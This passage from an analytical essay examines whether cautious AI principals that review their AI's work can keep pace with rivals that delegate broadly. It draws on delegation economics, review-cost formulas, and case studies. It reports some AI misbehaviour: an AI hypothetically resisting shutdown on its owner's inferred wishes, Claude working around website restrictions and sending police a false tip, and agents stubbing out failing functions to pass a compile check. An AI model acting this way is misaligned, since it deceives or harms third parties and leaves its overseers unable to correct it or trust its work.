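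A principal that will not lie, steal or cause suffering gives up every advantage that requires those things. Christiano accepts that strong scruples probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to "crush anyone unscrupulous". But he expects, without being confident, that most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources. Dai suggests in the comments that a rival might choose a method that causes great suffering so that decent people could not copy it. Christiano is not sure that this is possible.

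Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on. Some readers of the same list thought the assumption plainly false. The disagreement is partly about who is doing the copying. Christiano had in mind a large human majority, which can stop a minority from doing something harmful, whereas a lone Reviewer cannot stop an unscrupulous rival of equal size.

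### Strategies that the owner does not understand

An aggressive principal's AI may find plans that no human could understand. Dai argued in a comment on Christiano's post that a cautious principal's AI could not match them, because it accepts correction and respects its user's immediate wishes, even mistaken ones. If the user does not see why an obscure resource will matter in thirty years, they will never ask for it. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman machine. A human player may well notice that the machine is getting better positions, but can respond only by handing every move to another machine.

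Christiano replied that the cautious AI can find its own plan, using planning methods as good as its rival's, and so does not have to copy the rival. He also had a broader request in mind than Dai supposed, in which the user asks for money and continued control over it, and leaves the AI to decide whether a car company is the way to get it. The AI would follow the user's *preferences on reflection*, which are roughly what the user would want after thinking the matter through. A user who realised that rivals were gathering more useful resources would, on reflection, want the AI to gather them too.

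Dai objected that Christiano seemed to treat the user's wishes as narrow when arguing that the AI would be safe, and as broad when arguing that it would be competitive. An AI that acts on its owner's reflective preferences might also conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the owner would want it to keep running, and resist being switched off. Christiano answered that if a well-calibrated AI ever decided not to accept correction, it should be right on average, and that an owner's wish to stay in control is one of the wishes the AI has to respect.

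Even if Christiano is right, the Reviewer's AI could match a rival's plans only if the assembly stopped checking each acquisition. The Reviewer would have to delegate the gathering of resources as broadly as the Delegator does, and debate only how to use them. That is a modest sacrifice if the AI is buying shares, but a large one if it is starting a war or settling land that nobody can later restore, because the assembly exists to debate irreversible steps like these.

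### An opponent with nothing to save for

Competing now and deciding later makes sense only if resources remain at the end. A settler who wanted a happy life but copied the Pure Expansionist, burning every star system on the way, would have nothing left to live on.

Burning some systems would make sense for any actor. The Reinvestor would gain by burning one system to claim two that a rival would otherwise have taken. If burning a system gained only half a system on average, the Reinvestor would refuse and the Pure Expansionist would go ahead. The Pure Expansionist's special advantage comes entirely from moves like this, which gain some speed but destroy more than they bring in. There may not be many of them. If a ship can reach its top speed on a small part of a system's energy, burning the rest achieves nothing.

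A Pure Expansionist that would refuse any pact to slow down may also like building weapons. If attack is easy in space, its neighbours would have to maintain large forces with no prospect of a treaty.

The Pure Expansionist is a little unfair as an example, because whoever raises it can pick the opponent's values freely. Many of the disadvantages could also affect either side, since a cruel principal may have frail people to protect or taboos of its own. The example shows that the strategy-stealing assumption cannot hold against every conceivable opponent, but unscrupulous rivals are a more practical concern because they already exist.

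### The price of copying

For any advantage that an aggressive principal might have, it is worth asking whether a cautious one could copy it and what it would have to give up. The answers for the Reviewer vary a great deal:

| The rival's advantage | Could the Reviewer copy it? | What copying would cost |
|---|---|---|
| A better investment plan | Yes | Almost nothing |
| AI that gathers resources without review | Yes | Control over how it gathers them |
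| Goals that no argument can change | Partly, by limiting contact with outsiders | The chance to learn from them |
| Willingness to lie and steal | Yes | Its principles |
| A threat to destroy everything | Only by bluffing or staking all it has | Possibly everything |
| Burning whatever it captures | Yes | The resources it wanted |

The Reviewer would also have to act in time. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined a duel between two gunmen with equally fast reactions. One decides to copy the other's strategy, but that strategy is to shoot first, so he is killed before he can copy it. Another commenter replied that the assumption is only that an equally good strategy was available, not that an actor should wait to copy its rival. The dead gunman could have shot first, as this commenter pointed out, but only by giving up caution.

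How much the Reviewer should be willing to sacrifice to copy its rivals depends on what it would lose by falling behind. If their growth leaves its holdings intact, refusing to copy them only reduces its share of the total. If whoever moves first takes everything, the Reviewer has to copy them, almost whatever it must sacrifice, or find someone with the power to forbid the move.

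## Why handing more decisions to AI can make an actor faster

The Reviewer could adopt all its rivals' methods and still fall behind, because people need time to check what its AI proposes. How far it falls behind depends on how long a check takes compared with the work itself.

Suppose an AI takes *a* hours to do a task, and people then spend *h* hours reviewing each task in a fraction *r* of cases. The average time per task is:

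> a + r × h

Suppose an AI takes an hour to do a task (a = 1) and a person takes an hour to check it (h = 1). A Reviewer that checks every task spends two hours on each. A Delegator that checks one task in ten averages 1.1 hours, so it works about 1.8 times as fast. Now suppose both get an AI that finishes in six minutes (a = 0.1), while checking still takes a person an hour. The Reviewer's time per task falls to 1.1 hours and the Delegator's to 0.2, so the same improvement helps the Delegator much more and makes it 5.5 times as fast as the Reviewer. If the AI took no time at all, only the checking would be left, and the Delegator would be ten times as fast.

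*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same pressure in terms of cost. Computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result rises because competent checkers are scarce and the consequences of long tasks take time to appear. Chatbots and image generators succeeded early partly because anyone can judge their output at a glance. In the paper's model, as AI agents take on longer and more complex work, firms skip verification rather than slow down, and hidden risks build up.

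### When skipping review stops paying

Suppose each unreviewed task has a 1 per cent chance of an error that costs L, and that review catches every such error. The Delegator leaves nine tasks in ten unreviewed, so it loses 0.009 × L per task on average. With the faster AI, the Delegator still earns more per hour than the Reviewer until L reaches about 91 times the value of a task. With the slower AI, light review stops paying at 50 times. Faster AI therefore makes it sensible to risk larger errors. The general formula for the break-even loss, where v is the value of a task and p is the chance of an error, is:

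> L = v × h / (p × (a + h))

However fast the AI becomes, the break-even loss never exceeds v/p, which is 100 times the value of a task in this example. If an error causes a larger loss than that, an unreviewed task loses more on average than it earns, and working faster only adds to the losses. But a principal that bears only half the damage, because the rest falls on customers or neighbours, will tolerate errors twice as large.

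The fraction r does not appear in the formula, so if all tasks are alike, a principal that wants the highest average return should review either everything or nothing. Reviewing one task in ten makes sense only if some tasks are riskier than others and somebody can tell which ones are.

The model assumes that work stops during each review. In practice, ten people could keep up with an AI that finishes ten tasks an hour. Each result would arrive an hour late, but the Reviewer would get through as much work as before, while spending more on wages. This works for loan applications, which don't depend on each other, but not for a negotiation or a line of research in which each step depends on the last. Copying an AI is also much easier than training a reviewer, and a thousand copies of this one would need ten thousand reviewers. The Reviewer could use a second AI to check the first, but would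 then be delegating the review.

Averages are also misleading when an actor cannot recover from a loss. At five tasks an hour, day and night, the Delegator leaves about 39,000 tasks a year unreviewed. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining the Delegator, the chance of ruin is about one in three in a year and 98 per cent in ten years. About two-thirds of Delegators would survive the first year, and each would have done 5.5 times as much work as a Reviewer. Delegators as a group could therefore pull ahead of Reviewers even if hardly any of them lasted a decade.

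### Formal and real authority

Owners had reasons to limit delegation long before AI, and many of those reasons concern the delegate's motives. The standard analysis, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board and may themselves approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

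In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and an agent, such as a chief executive and a division manager, consider several projects that look alike at first. Each can work to find out what the projects would yield. If the principal finds out, it picks the project that suits it best. Otherwise it should approve the agent's proposal, because overruling the agent would mean choosing blindly. The agent then has real authority over the decision, even though the principal keeps formal authority.

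If the principal hands over formal authority as well, the agent works harder at finding good projects, since nobody can overrule the choice. Aghion and Tirole call this initiative. The principal pays for it with a loss of control, because an informed agent will pick its own favourite. For given levels of effort, the average loss follows from their formulas:

> E × e × (1 − α) × B

Here E is the chance that the principal is informed, e is the chance that the agent is, and B is what the principal would get from its own favourite project. The agent's favourite gives the principal only a fraction α of B, so α measures how closely their interests match. The loss arises only when both are informed. If only one of them is informed, that one's choice prevails, regardless of who has the formal right to decide.

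Suppose B is 100, E and e are both 0.5, and full delegation raises e to 0.7 without changing E. If α is 0.6, delegating lowers the principal's expected payoff from 65 to 57. If α is 0.9, delegating raises it from 72.5 to 78. The agent's initiative increases by the same amount in both cases, but the principal loses less by giving up control when the agent wants nearly the same things.

An intent-aligned AI has no preferred projects of its own, so α is 1 and the principal loses no control by delegating. Delegating also brings no gain in initiative, because an obedient AI doesn't need the prospect of getting its own way to work hard. But it still saves the principal time. In the model, a principal whose agent shares its interests and nearly always finds the best project has almost no reason to investigate projects itself.

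Obedience therefore removes most of the usual reason not to delegate. An obedient AI can still make mistakes, but these should become rarer as AI improves. The principal's uncertainty about its own aims is harder to remove. Aghion and Tirole assume that every project has a definite value to the principal, which either party can discover by investigating. The Reviewer's assembly has not decided what its resources are for, so some of its projects have no definite value yet. When the assembly debates them, it is deciding what the AI should try to do, not checking the AI's work.

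The assembly could also keep all its formal authority but lose real control over decisions. Aghion and Tirole show that superiors approve more proposals unexamined when they have too many subordinates to supervise. Urgency has the same effect. If a product will soon be obsolete, each week of investigation shortens the time it can be sold, so the superior approves it after a quick look. An assembly whose AI makes ten urgent proposals an hour is both overloaded and rushed, so it might become a Delegator without ever voting to.

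### An assistant that asks only when it matters

One reply is that good assistants learn which decisions their employer cares about and make the rest without asking. Bosses already work this way to some extent. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who build a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters, and others who let a subordinate start a project without approval but stop it later if it is going badly enough. Firms have traditionally kept long-term investment and bargaining with unions at headquarters, while divisions often handle their own purchasing and manufacturing.

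An AI that knew its principal well could sort decisions in the same way. If only one task in a hundred needed an hour of human review, an AI that otherwise took six minutes per task would average 6.6 minutes. It would get through only 9 per cent less work than an AI that never asked for review.

But the most important questions may also take the longest to answer. Suppose one task in 10,000 goes to the assembly, which debates it for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If the AI has to wait, its average time per task doubles to 0.2 hours. If it can do other work in the meantime, the Reviewer loses little unless the opportunity passes before the assembly votes. The AI must also recognise which questions are important, which can be difficult because a large and irreversible change may consist of hundreds of small steps that each seem too minor to ask about. The reply is persuasive for most commercial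 work, where opportunities recur and owners can reverse many mistakes, but much weaker for a contest that one early move can settle.

### Hiring a manager who wants to grow

Delegation can help an actor even when it saves no time, because it can change what rivals do. In the 1980s, several economists, including John Vickers (1985), studied owners who care only about profit but hire managers with different incentives. In Vickers's version, the manager pursues profit plus a bonus for every unit the firm sells. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011) uses the same incentive. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987), owners instead reward a mixture of profit and sales revenue, with much the same result.

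Suppose two firms make the same product. The price starts at 12 above the cost of making a unit and falls by 1 for each unit that either firm sells, so the profit on each unit is 12 minus the two firms' total output. If both firms maximise their own profit, each makes 4 units and earns 4 per unit, for a profit of 16.

Now one owner hires a manager and offers a bonus of 3 per unit. The bonus need not cost the owner anything, since a lower salary can offset it. The manager behaves as if each unit were 3 cheaper to make, and so produces more. The rival knows about the bonus and expects this extra output, so it cuts its own to keep the price from falling too far. The first firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9. The rival's owner can respond by offering a manager a bonus per unit too. When both owners choose the bonus that is best given the other's choice, each offers 2.4 per unit and earns only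 11.52.

| Who has a growth-minded manager | Output of each firm | Profit per unit | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| The first firm only | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

An owner who refuses to copy and maximises profit against a rival with a bonus of 2.4 earns 10.24, less than the 11.52 from copying. So each owner does better with a growth-minded manager whatever the other does, and together they earn 23 instead of 32. The competition is negative-sum for the owners, though customers get lower prices. Public contracts could also help the owners avoid this loss. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that suitable contracts can make any efficient outcome of the game its only equilibrium.

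Growth-minded managers help their owners in this example because the rival retreats when the first firm expands. Fershtman and Judd also consider firms that sell slightly different products and compete on price. In that case, a firm that cuts its price provokes a cut from its rival, so owners do better with managers who are less aggressive than a profit-maximiser, and both firms earn more. The incentive to distort a manager's aims also fades as the number of firms grows. It can also change when one firm supplies the other with an essential component, as in Fanti and Scrimitore (2017), *The endogeneous choice of delegation in a duopoly with outsourcing*. The supplier tells its manager to hold back because it profits from the rival's purchases, and delegation leaves both firms better off when they compete on quantity.

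Acting faster can hurt an actor if it makes a rival respond sooner. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms whose pricing algorithms start with high prices and gradually learn to undercut each other. Each owner chooses how fast its algorithm learns. In markets where undercutting gains more against a high-priced rival than a low-priced one, a faster algorithm slows the rival's learning, so each owner wants to be as fast as possible. In markets where the reverse is true, a faster algorithm makes the rival cut its price sooner, which ends the profitable period for both. Even then the best delay can be small. In one such example, the best learning speed is about 0.91 against a rival whose speed is 1. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues also report from continuing work that owners in zero-sum contests always gain by speeding up, which puts the Reviewer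 at a disadvantage wherever the prize is fixed.

Acting first is not always an advantage either. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's model, the owners announce their managers' bonuses, and then the managers choose output one at a time. With the same demand and costs as before, the first firm to choose would earn 8 and the second 12. The second owner offers a generous bonus, so the first manager knows the second firm will produce a lot and produces less in response.

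### Rivals must see the commitment and believe it

The growth-minded manager is useful only if the rival knows about the bonus and expects it to last. Suppose the rival has cut its output to 3 because it expects the first firm to make 6. The first firm's owner could then earn 20.25 instead of 18 by secretly telling the manager to make only 4.5. A rival that suspects this has no reason to cut its output so far. If the owner can always change the order in secret, each firm goes back to making 4 units and earning 16.

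Fershtman and Judd think managers will learn each other's incentives over time, since firms seldom change their contracts. Economists disagree about how accurately a rival has to observe those incentives. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos review models in which the advantage disappears if the rival's observation is slightly inaccurate or has a small cost, and others in which some of the advantage survives.

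Obedient AI makes secret orders even less credible as commitments. In *Game-Playing Agents* (1991), Katz argues that secret contracts cannot serve as commitments when everyone knows that the agent shares the principal's preferences and that a contract can solve the usual problems of managing the agent. An obedient AI comes close to meeting those conditions. Human managers often don't, and ordinary features of their contracts, such as how they share risk, can accidentally commit them to a course of action. A rival expects an obedient AI to do whatever suits its owner at the time, and so discounts any claim that the AI has orders to expand.

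An owner who wanted the strategic advantage would have to give the AI instructions that even the owner could not cancel, and then let rivals inspect them. The Delegator would have to give up both review and the ability to call the AI off if circumstances changed. The Pure Expansionist doesn't have to bind itself this way, because it would never want to cancel an order to grow. Any rival that knows what it wants already has reason to believe it will keep expanding.

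## What firms and AI agents show about broad delegation

Whether delegation is worthwhile depends on how often unreviewed work goes wrong and how much it costs to check. Neither can be worked out from a theoretical model. Economists have measured the effects of delegation in ordinary firms, where headquarters can make decisions itself or leave them to local plant managers. Companies that use AI agents have also begun to produce evidence, mostly about software, where AI has advanced furthest.

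### Firms that let plant managers decide

*Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) found that firms that had delegated more to their plant managers before the Great Recession of 2008 did better than centralised firms in the industries the crisis hit hardest. The paper used data on firms in ten OECD countries and on American establishments. In a recession, delegation could help a firm because local managers may know things about fast-changing conditions that headquarters doesn't, or hurt it because they may put off hard decisions such as layoffs. In a working-paper version, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2017) attributed about 15 per cent of the differences between countries' growth after the crisis to the way their firms were organised.

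This is evidence that delegation helps when circumstances change fast, though Aghion and colleagues add that it will be the wrong choice in many other environments. The firms also chose their own structures, so those that delegated may have differed in other ways. The result may not carry over to AI, because a plant manager's advantage is local knowledge that is slow to reach headquarters. If the Reviewer's AI can report from every plant within a minute, the people at headquarters may know as much as anyone on the spot, and only the time they take to decide would hold them back.

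Firms differ in how much they delegate partly because they differ in how much they trust people. *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) used data on who made decisions about investment, hiring, production and sales in almost 4,000 firms in the United States, Europe and Asia. Firms with headquarters in high-trust regions left more of these decisions to their plant managers. Since such regions differ in many other ways, Bloom and colleagues also looked within multinational companies, and found that parent companies delegated more to a subsidiary when there was more trust between their two countries. This pattern held when they used only the part of trust predicted by religious similarity between the countries, which makes it less likely that successful delegation was producing the trust.

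Bloom and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that trust raises a country's productivity by letting its more efficient firms grow. A company can only grow so large if its chief executive must approve everything. An AI that reliably did what its principal wanted would loosen this limit for any principal willing to rely on it, including small firms in places where people distrust strangers. But two principals with the same AI could still trust it to different degrees, as the Delegator and the Reviewer do.

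### A company that ran out of reviewers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. Output meant the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally check before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer completed 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target after ten months.

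AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after adopting AI, compared this with the change among coworkers in the same month, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, and the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although people who were already becoming more productive may have used AI more.

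The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent. For every 100 pull requests before the change, about 11 went through without human review. Afterwards there were 310, and about 99 went through without it. This was a ninefold increase, even though people were reviewing more than twice as many pull requests as before.

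The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent, and most of the extra work reviewers took on was approving changes without comment. AI did more of the reviewing, covering about 84 per cent of pull requests by the end. The company's target was for output, but meeting it made the company much more like a Delegator. This resembles the overloaded assembly that stops checking proposals without ever voting to stop, except that late in the study the company deliberately set up automatic approval for some changes.

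Code quality did not visibly decline. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They also regard the gain as closer to an upper bound than to an average, because the company had many new projects and no limit on AI spending.

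Public projects show a similar connection between automation and review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI software in the open. It reports that, throughout the period, people reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the most automated work, the rate fell below 30 per cent.

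The contributors behind that last figure already had a review rate of only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so handing work to many agents does not fully explain it. People who were already content to skip review seem to have adopted automation most eagerly, and then to have skipped review even more. Among rival principals, equal access to the same AI would therefore widen an existing difference in caution.

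### A million lines in eleven days

A recent example of broad delegation is the rewrite of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, the engineer Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude did this in 11 days for around $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and says the team would never have spent that long on it. Delegation therefore made it worthwhile to do a project that the team would otherwise not have done.

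Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and the comparison with three engineers is a personal estimate. But Anthropic's coding tool has run on the new version since June 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found signs of it in his copy of the tool.

No human read every line before Sumner accepted the change, which added about a million lines. If a careful reader needed five seconds a line, reading them all would have taken about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. Ten readers would have needed three and a half weeks, more than twice as long as the whole project took. Instead, for each copy of Claude that wrote code, two others searched the code for mistakes, seeing only the proposed change and not the writer's reasoning. Sumner checked whether these reviewers were catching real errors, read samples of the code, and corrected the instructions when a mistake kept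 recurring.

Bun also had an existing test suite with over a million individual checks, which worked regardless of the language Bun was written in. Few tasks come with such a complete definition of success. A principal who wants to negotiate a treaty or choose a site for a city has nothing comparable, so the example is mainly evidence about work that machines can check easily.

Even here, Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. One involved a check that contained a step the program needed. The check ran in every version of the program in the old language, but its nearest equivalent in Rust runs only in test versions, so the program worked in testing and failed in certain cases after release.

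### More code and slightly more software

Faster work at one stage is worth little if the next stage can't keep up. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With all the tools available by late 2025, developers made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes) but released only 30 per cent more software.

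The contrast is a little exaggerated, since the 180 per cent includes work by unsupervised agents, whose effect on releases was not measurable. Without them, the comparison is between 140 per cent and 30 per cent, which is still a large drop between writing code and releasing it.

Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. With the values that best fit their data on autocomplete, an early tool that only suggests code as a person types, the model becomes:

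> Y = (0.75 × X⁻³ + 0.25 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the output of the previous stage, H is human effort and Y is the output of the present stage, each as a multiple of its level before AI. If human effort stays at 1, Y can never exceed 1.59, however large X becomes. Applying the formula at each of the five later stages shows how much unlimited code could add:

| Stage | Gain from autocomplete | Model's limit with unlimited code | Gain from interactive agents |
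|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | None | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 59% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 32% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 20% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

If AI only wrote code, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by about 9 per cent. The interactive agents, which work alongside a developer, raised releases by more than this because they also helped with later stages. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and it fits the data only roughly, but it explains why a Delegator might gain little at first and a great deal later. As long as people remain essential at several stages, removing them from one changes the final output only slightly. Removing them from the last stages would let through all the work that had been waiting for them.

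The relation between code and results is similar at Anthropic. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could achieve, assuming a line of code was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree.

METR later sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to measure how fast its models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result as 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. It also relies mostly on tasks with clear answers,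 so it may not apply to messier work, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to copy Anthropic's way of working. If the acceleration is real, the feedback loop in which AI helps build its successor may already have begun. But METR measured the effect of using AI, and a company that reviewed all its AI's work might have gained much of the same benefit.

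Agents are also becoming able to do whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of them. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. That is rapid progress for one year, but the agent still fell short on nearly three projects in five. By the break-even formula for skipping review, even an AI that finished instantly should not do such projects unchecked if a failure costs more than about 1.7 times what a project is worth. In October 2025 that limit was barely above the project's value.

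### Which costs would obedience remove?

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case from July, according to Fortune, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

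Anthropic judged the harm to be minimal, but it still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The review-cost model leaves out this drawback of delegation. After an accident, a principal may restrict its AI across a whole class of work, most of which was going well. A Delegator that has several such accidents could lose much of the time it saved by skipping review.

Better alignment would prevent many accidents of this kind. If the owner wants the AI to respect a restriction, an intent-aligned AI will stop or ask. It could still act wrongly out of ignorance, for example by mistaking a real website for part of a test.

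An AI that misreads its principal's wishes is a harder case. During the Bun project, Sumner asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, which is a first basic check on code. They did so by replacing the functions that failed with empty ones, which satisfied the literal instruction. An AI that tried to do what Sumner wanted would probably know better, but many instructions are less clear than this one, and sometimes the principal has not worked out what it wants. Sumner noticed the problem and ended it within hours by changing one instruction, which a principal that never looked at the work could not have done.

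*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that agents working together on software and consulting tasks could act less safely than one agent alone. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, a failure familiar from human offices. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but letting the agents discuss the work or criticise each other did not.

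Obedience might not fix this, since each agent could sincerely want what the principal wants and still believe that another agent was dealing with the problem. However, the remedy takes little effort and doesn't require a human to review each decision. Sumner's method also gave specific agents the sole job of finding faults, which may be why it worked better than general discussion among equals. A well-organised Delegator could therefore avoid much of this disadvantage while staying fast.

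Owners would still be liable for damage their AIs caused, and their liability might grow. The owner of an unreliable AI can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. If AIs were known to do what their owners want, a court would have more reason to treat the damage as something the owner had ordered or carelessly allowed. How much liability slows the Delegator depends on whether the victims can sue and whether the Delegator can pay.

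Errors of ability would also remain, like the missing step in Bun's released version.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies follows two rivals that differ only in how much they delegate. Aghion and colleagues come closest, but they studied delegation to humans, and their firms also differed in other ways. The study by He and colleagues compared developers within one company, while METR compared Anthropic with its own past. Demirer and colleagues compared people who adopted AI with people who had not, regardless of how much review they used. A direct test would randomly assign strict or light review to similar firms using the same AI, then measure which firms gained customers from the others.

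A study of broad delegation would have to be large as well as long to detect rare disasters. Suppose light review gives a firm a 1 per cent chance each year of a disastrous error. A study that followed one such firm for ten months would record no disaster 99 times in 100. To have a 95 per cent chance of observing at least one, researchers would need about 300 firm-years of data, such as 100 firms for three years. Short studies can also miss gains, since the company that set out to double its output took ten months to do so.

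Producing more may also fail to take anything from a rival. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four large marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. The number of new apps generally rose after mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of them had almost no users. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have had time to discover them.

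## Saving, patience and the cost of waiting

Two principals that own identical machines and delegate to the same AI will still grow at different rates if one spends more of its income. Saving is the simplest way for the Reinvestor to outgrow its rivals, since it requires no secret technology or unreviewed decisions. Economists have modelled saving for about a century, and in most standard models the most patient owner ends up with the wealth.

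### Why the patient end up owning the capital

Economists measure impatience with a *discount rate*, the rate at which someone marks down future benefits for each year of waiting. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a benefit a year away counts for about 3 per cent less than the same benefit today. Suppose a household lives off its investments and has logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of its spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. Every year it will spend a fraction of its wealth equal to its discount rate, so its wealth grows at the rate:

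> g = r − ρ

If the interest rate is 5 per cent, the wealth of a household that discounts the future at 1 per cent a year grows by 4 per cent a year, and that of a household that discounts it at 3 per cent grows by 2 per cent. If they start with equal wealth, the patient household will have 99 per cent of their combined wealth after about 230 years. The impatient household will still be about 100 times as rich as when it started.

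A household that discounted at more than 5 per cent would get poorer. The economist Takashi Hayashi describes a split between households as a general feature of the standard model. If the interest rate stays constant, some households' wealth grows without limit, while the wealth of the rest dwindles to nothing or to bare subsistence.

The interest rate may fall, because capital usually earns less as it becomes abundant. Once interest falls below 3 per cent, the household that discounts at 3 per cent starts to lose wealth as well as share. The patient household keeps saving until interest reaches 1 per cent, and by then the less patient one is losing 2 per cent of its wealth a year.

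In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey imagined families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. He assumed that some finite income brings the greatest satisfaction anyone can have, which he called bliss, and that nobody can survive below some minimum. Families whose discount rate is below the interest rate save until they reach bliss. The others use up their capital and then borrow until interest payments leave them barely enough to live on. Society ends up in two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

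Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of Ramsey's conjecture in which households have fixed discount rates and cannot borrow against their future wages. The most patient household ends up owning all the capital, and everyone else lives entirely on wages. The borrowing limit spares less patient households the crushing debts in Ramsey's version, but their wages might be low if AI did nearly all the work.

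The theorem depends only on who is most patient, not on how much more patient they are. A household that discounts at 1 per cent a year will eventually displace one that discounts at 1.1 per cent, but at a constant interest rate it would need about 4,600 years to reach a 99 per cent share, and few things about a principal stay fixed for that long.

Ramsey also considered people who care nothing for their heirs, start with no capital and spend all their savings before they die. The patient among them are richer in middle age, but they leave no fortune behind. The conjecture therefore fits firms, states and foundations better than individuals. It can also be weakened when new households keep joining the economy. Bouché and Pakhnin show in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that the less patient can then sometimes hold on to part of the capital.

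### Which investors survive

Investors also differ in how well they predict. According to the *market selection hypothesis*, markets move wealth towards people who make better decisions. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) illustrates this with traders who bet on a random event.

Suppose two equally rich traders bet once a year on a fair coin. One correctly believes that heads has a 50 per cent chance, and the other believes it has a 60 per cent chance. Each divides its stake between heads and tails according to its beliefs. The price of a claim that pays 1 on heads is then the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, initially 0.55. If the first toss is heads, the mistaken trader gains 9 per cent and the accurate one loses 9. If it is tails, the accurate trader gains 11 per cent and the mistaken one loses 11. After one head and one tail, the accurate trader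 is about 4 per cent richer than the other, and it will typically have 99 per cent of their combined wealth after about 225 tosses.

Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a *survival index*:

> survival index = ln β − Σ p × ln(p / q)

β is the trader's discount factor, or the value today of one unit of benefit a period from now (about 0.99 for a 1 per cent discount rate). The sum runs over all outcomes, where p is an outcome's true probability and q is the probability the trader gives it. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything.

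For the trader who believes in a 60 per cent chance of heads, the sum is 0.020, so the error does as much harm as two extra percentage points of impatience. A trader who made this error and discounted at 1 per cent would do almost exactly as well as an accurate one who discounted at 3 per cent. The harm recurs at every toss, so if the coin were tossed weekly, the same belief would do as much harm as about 106 extra percentage points of impatience a year. Among investors who trade often, accuracy can therefore easily matter more than patience.

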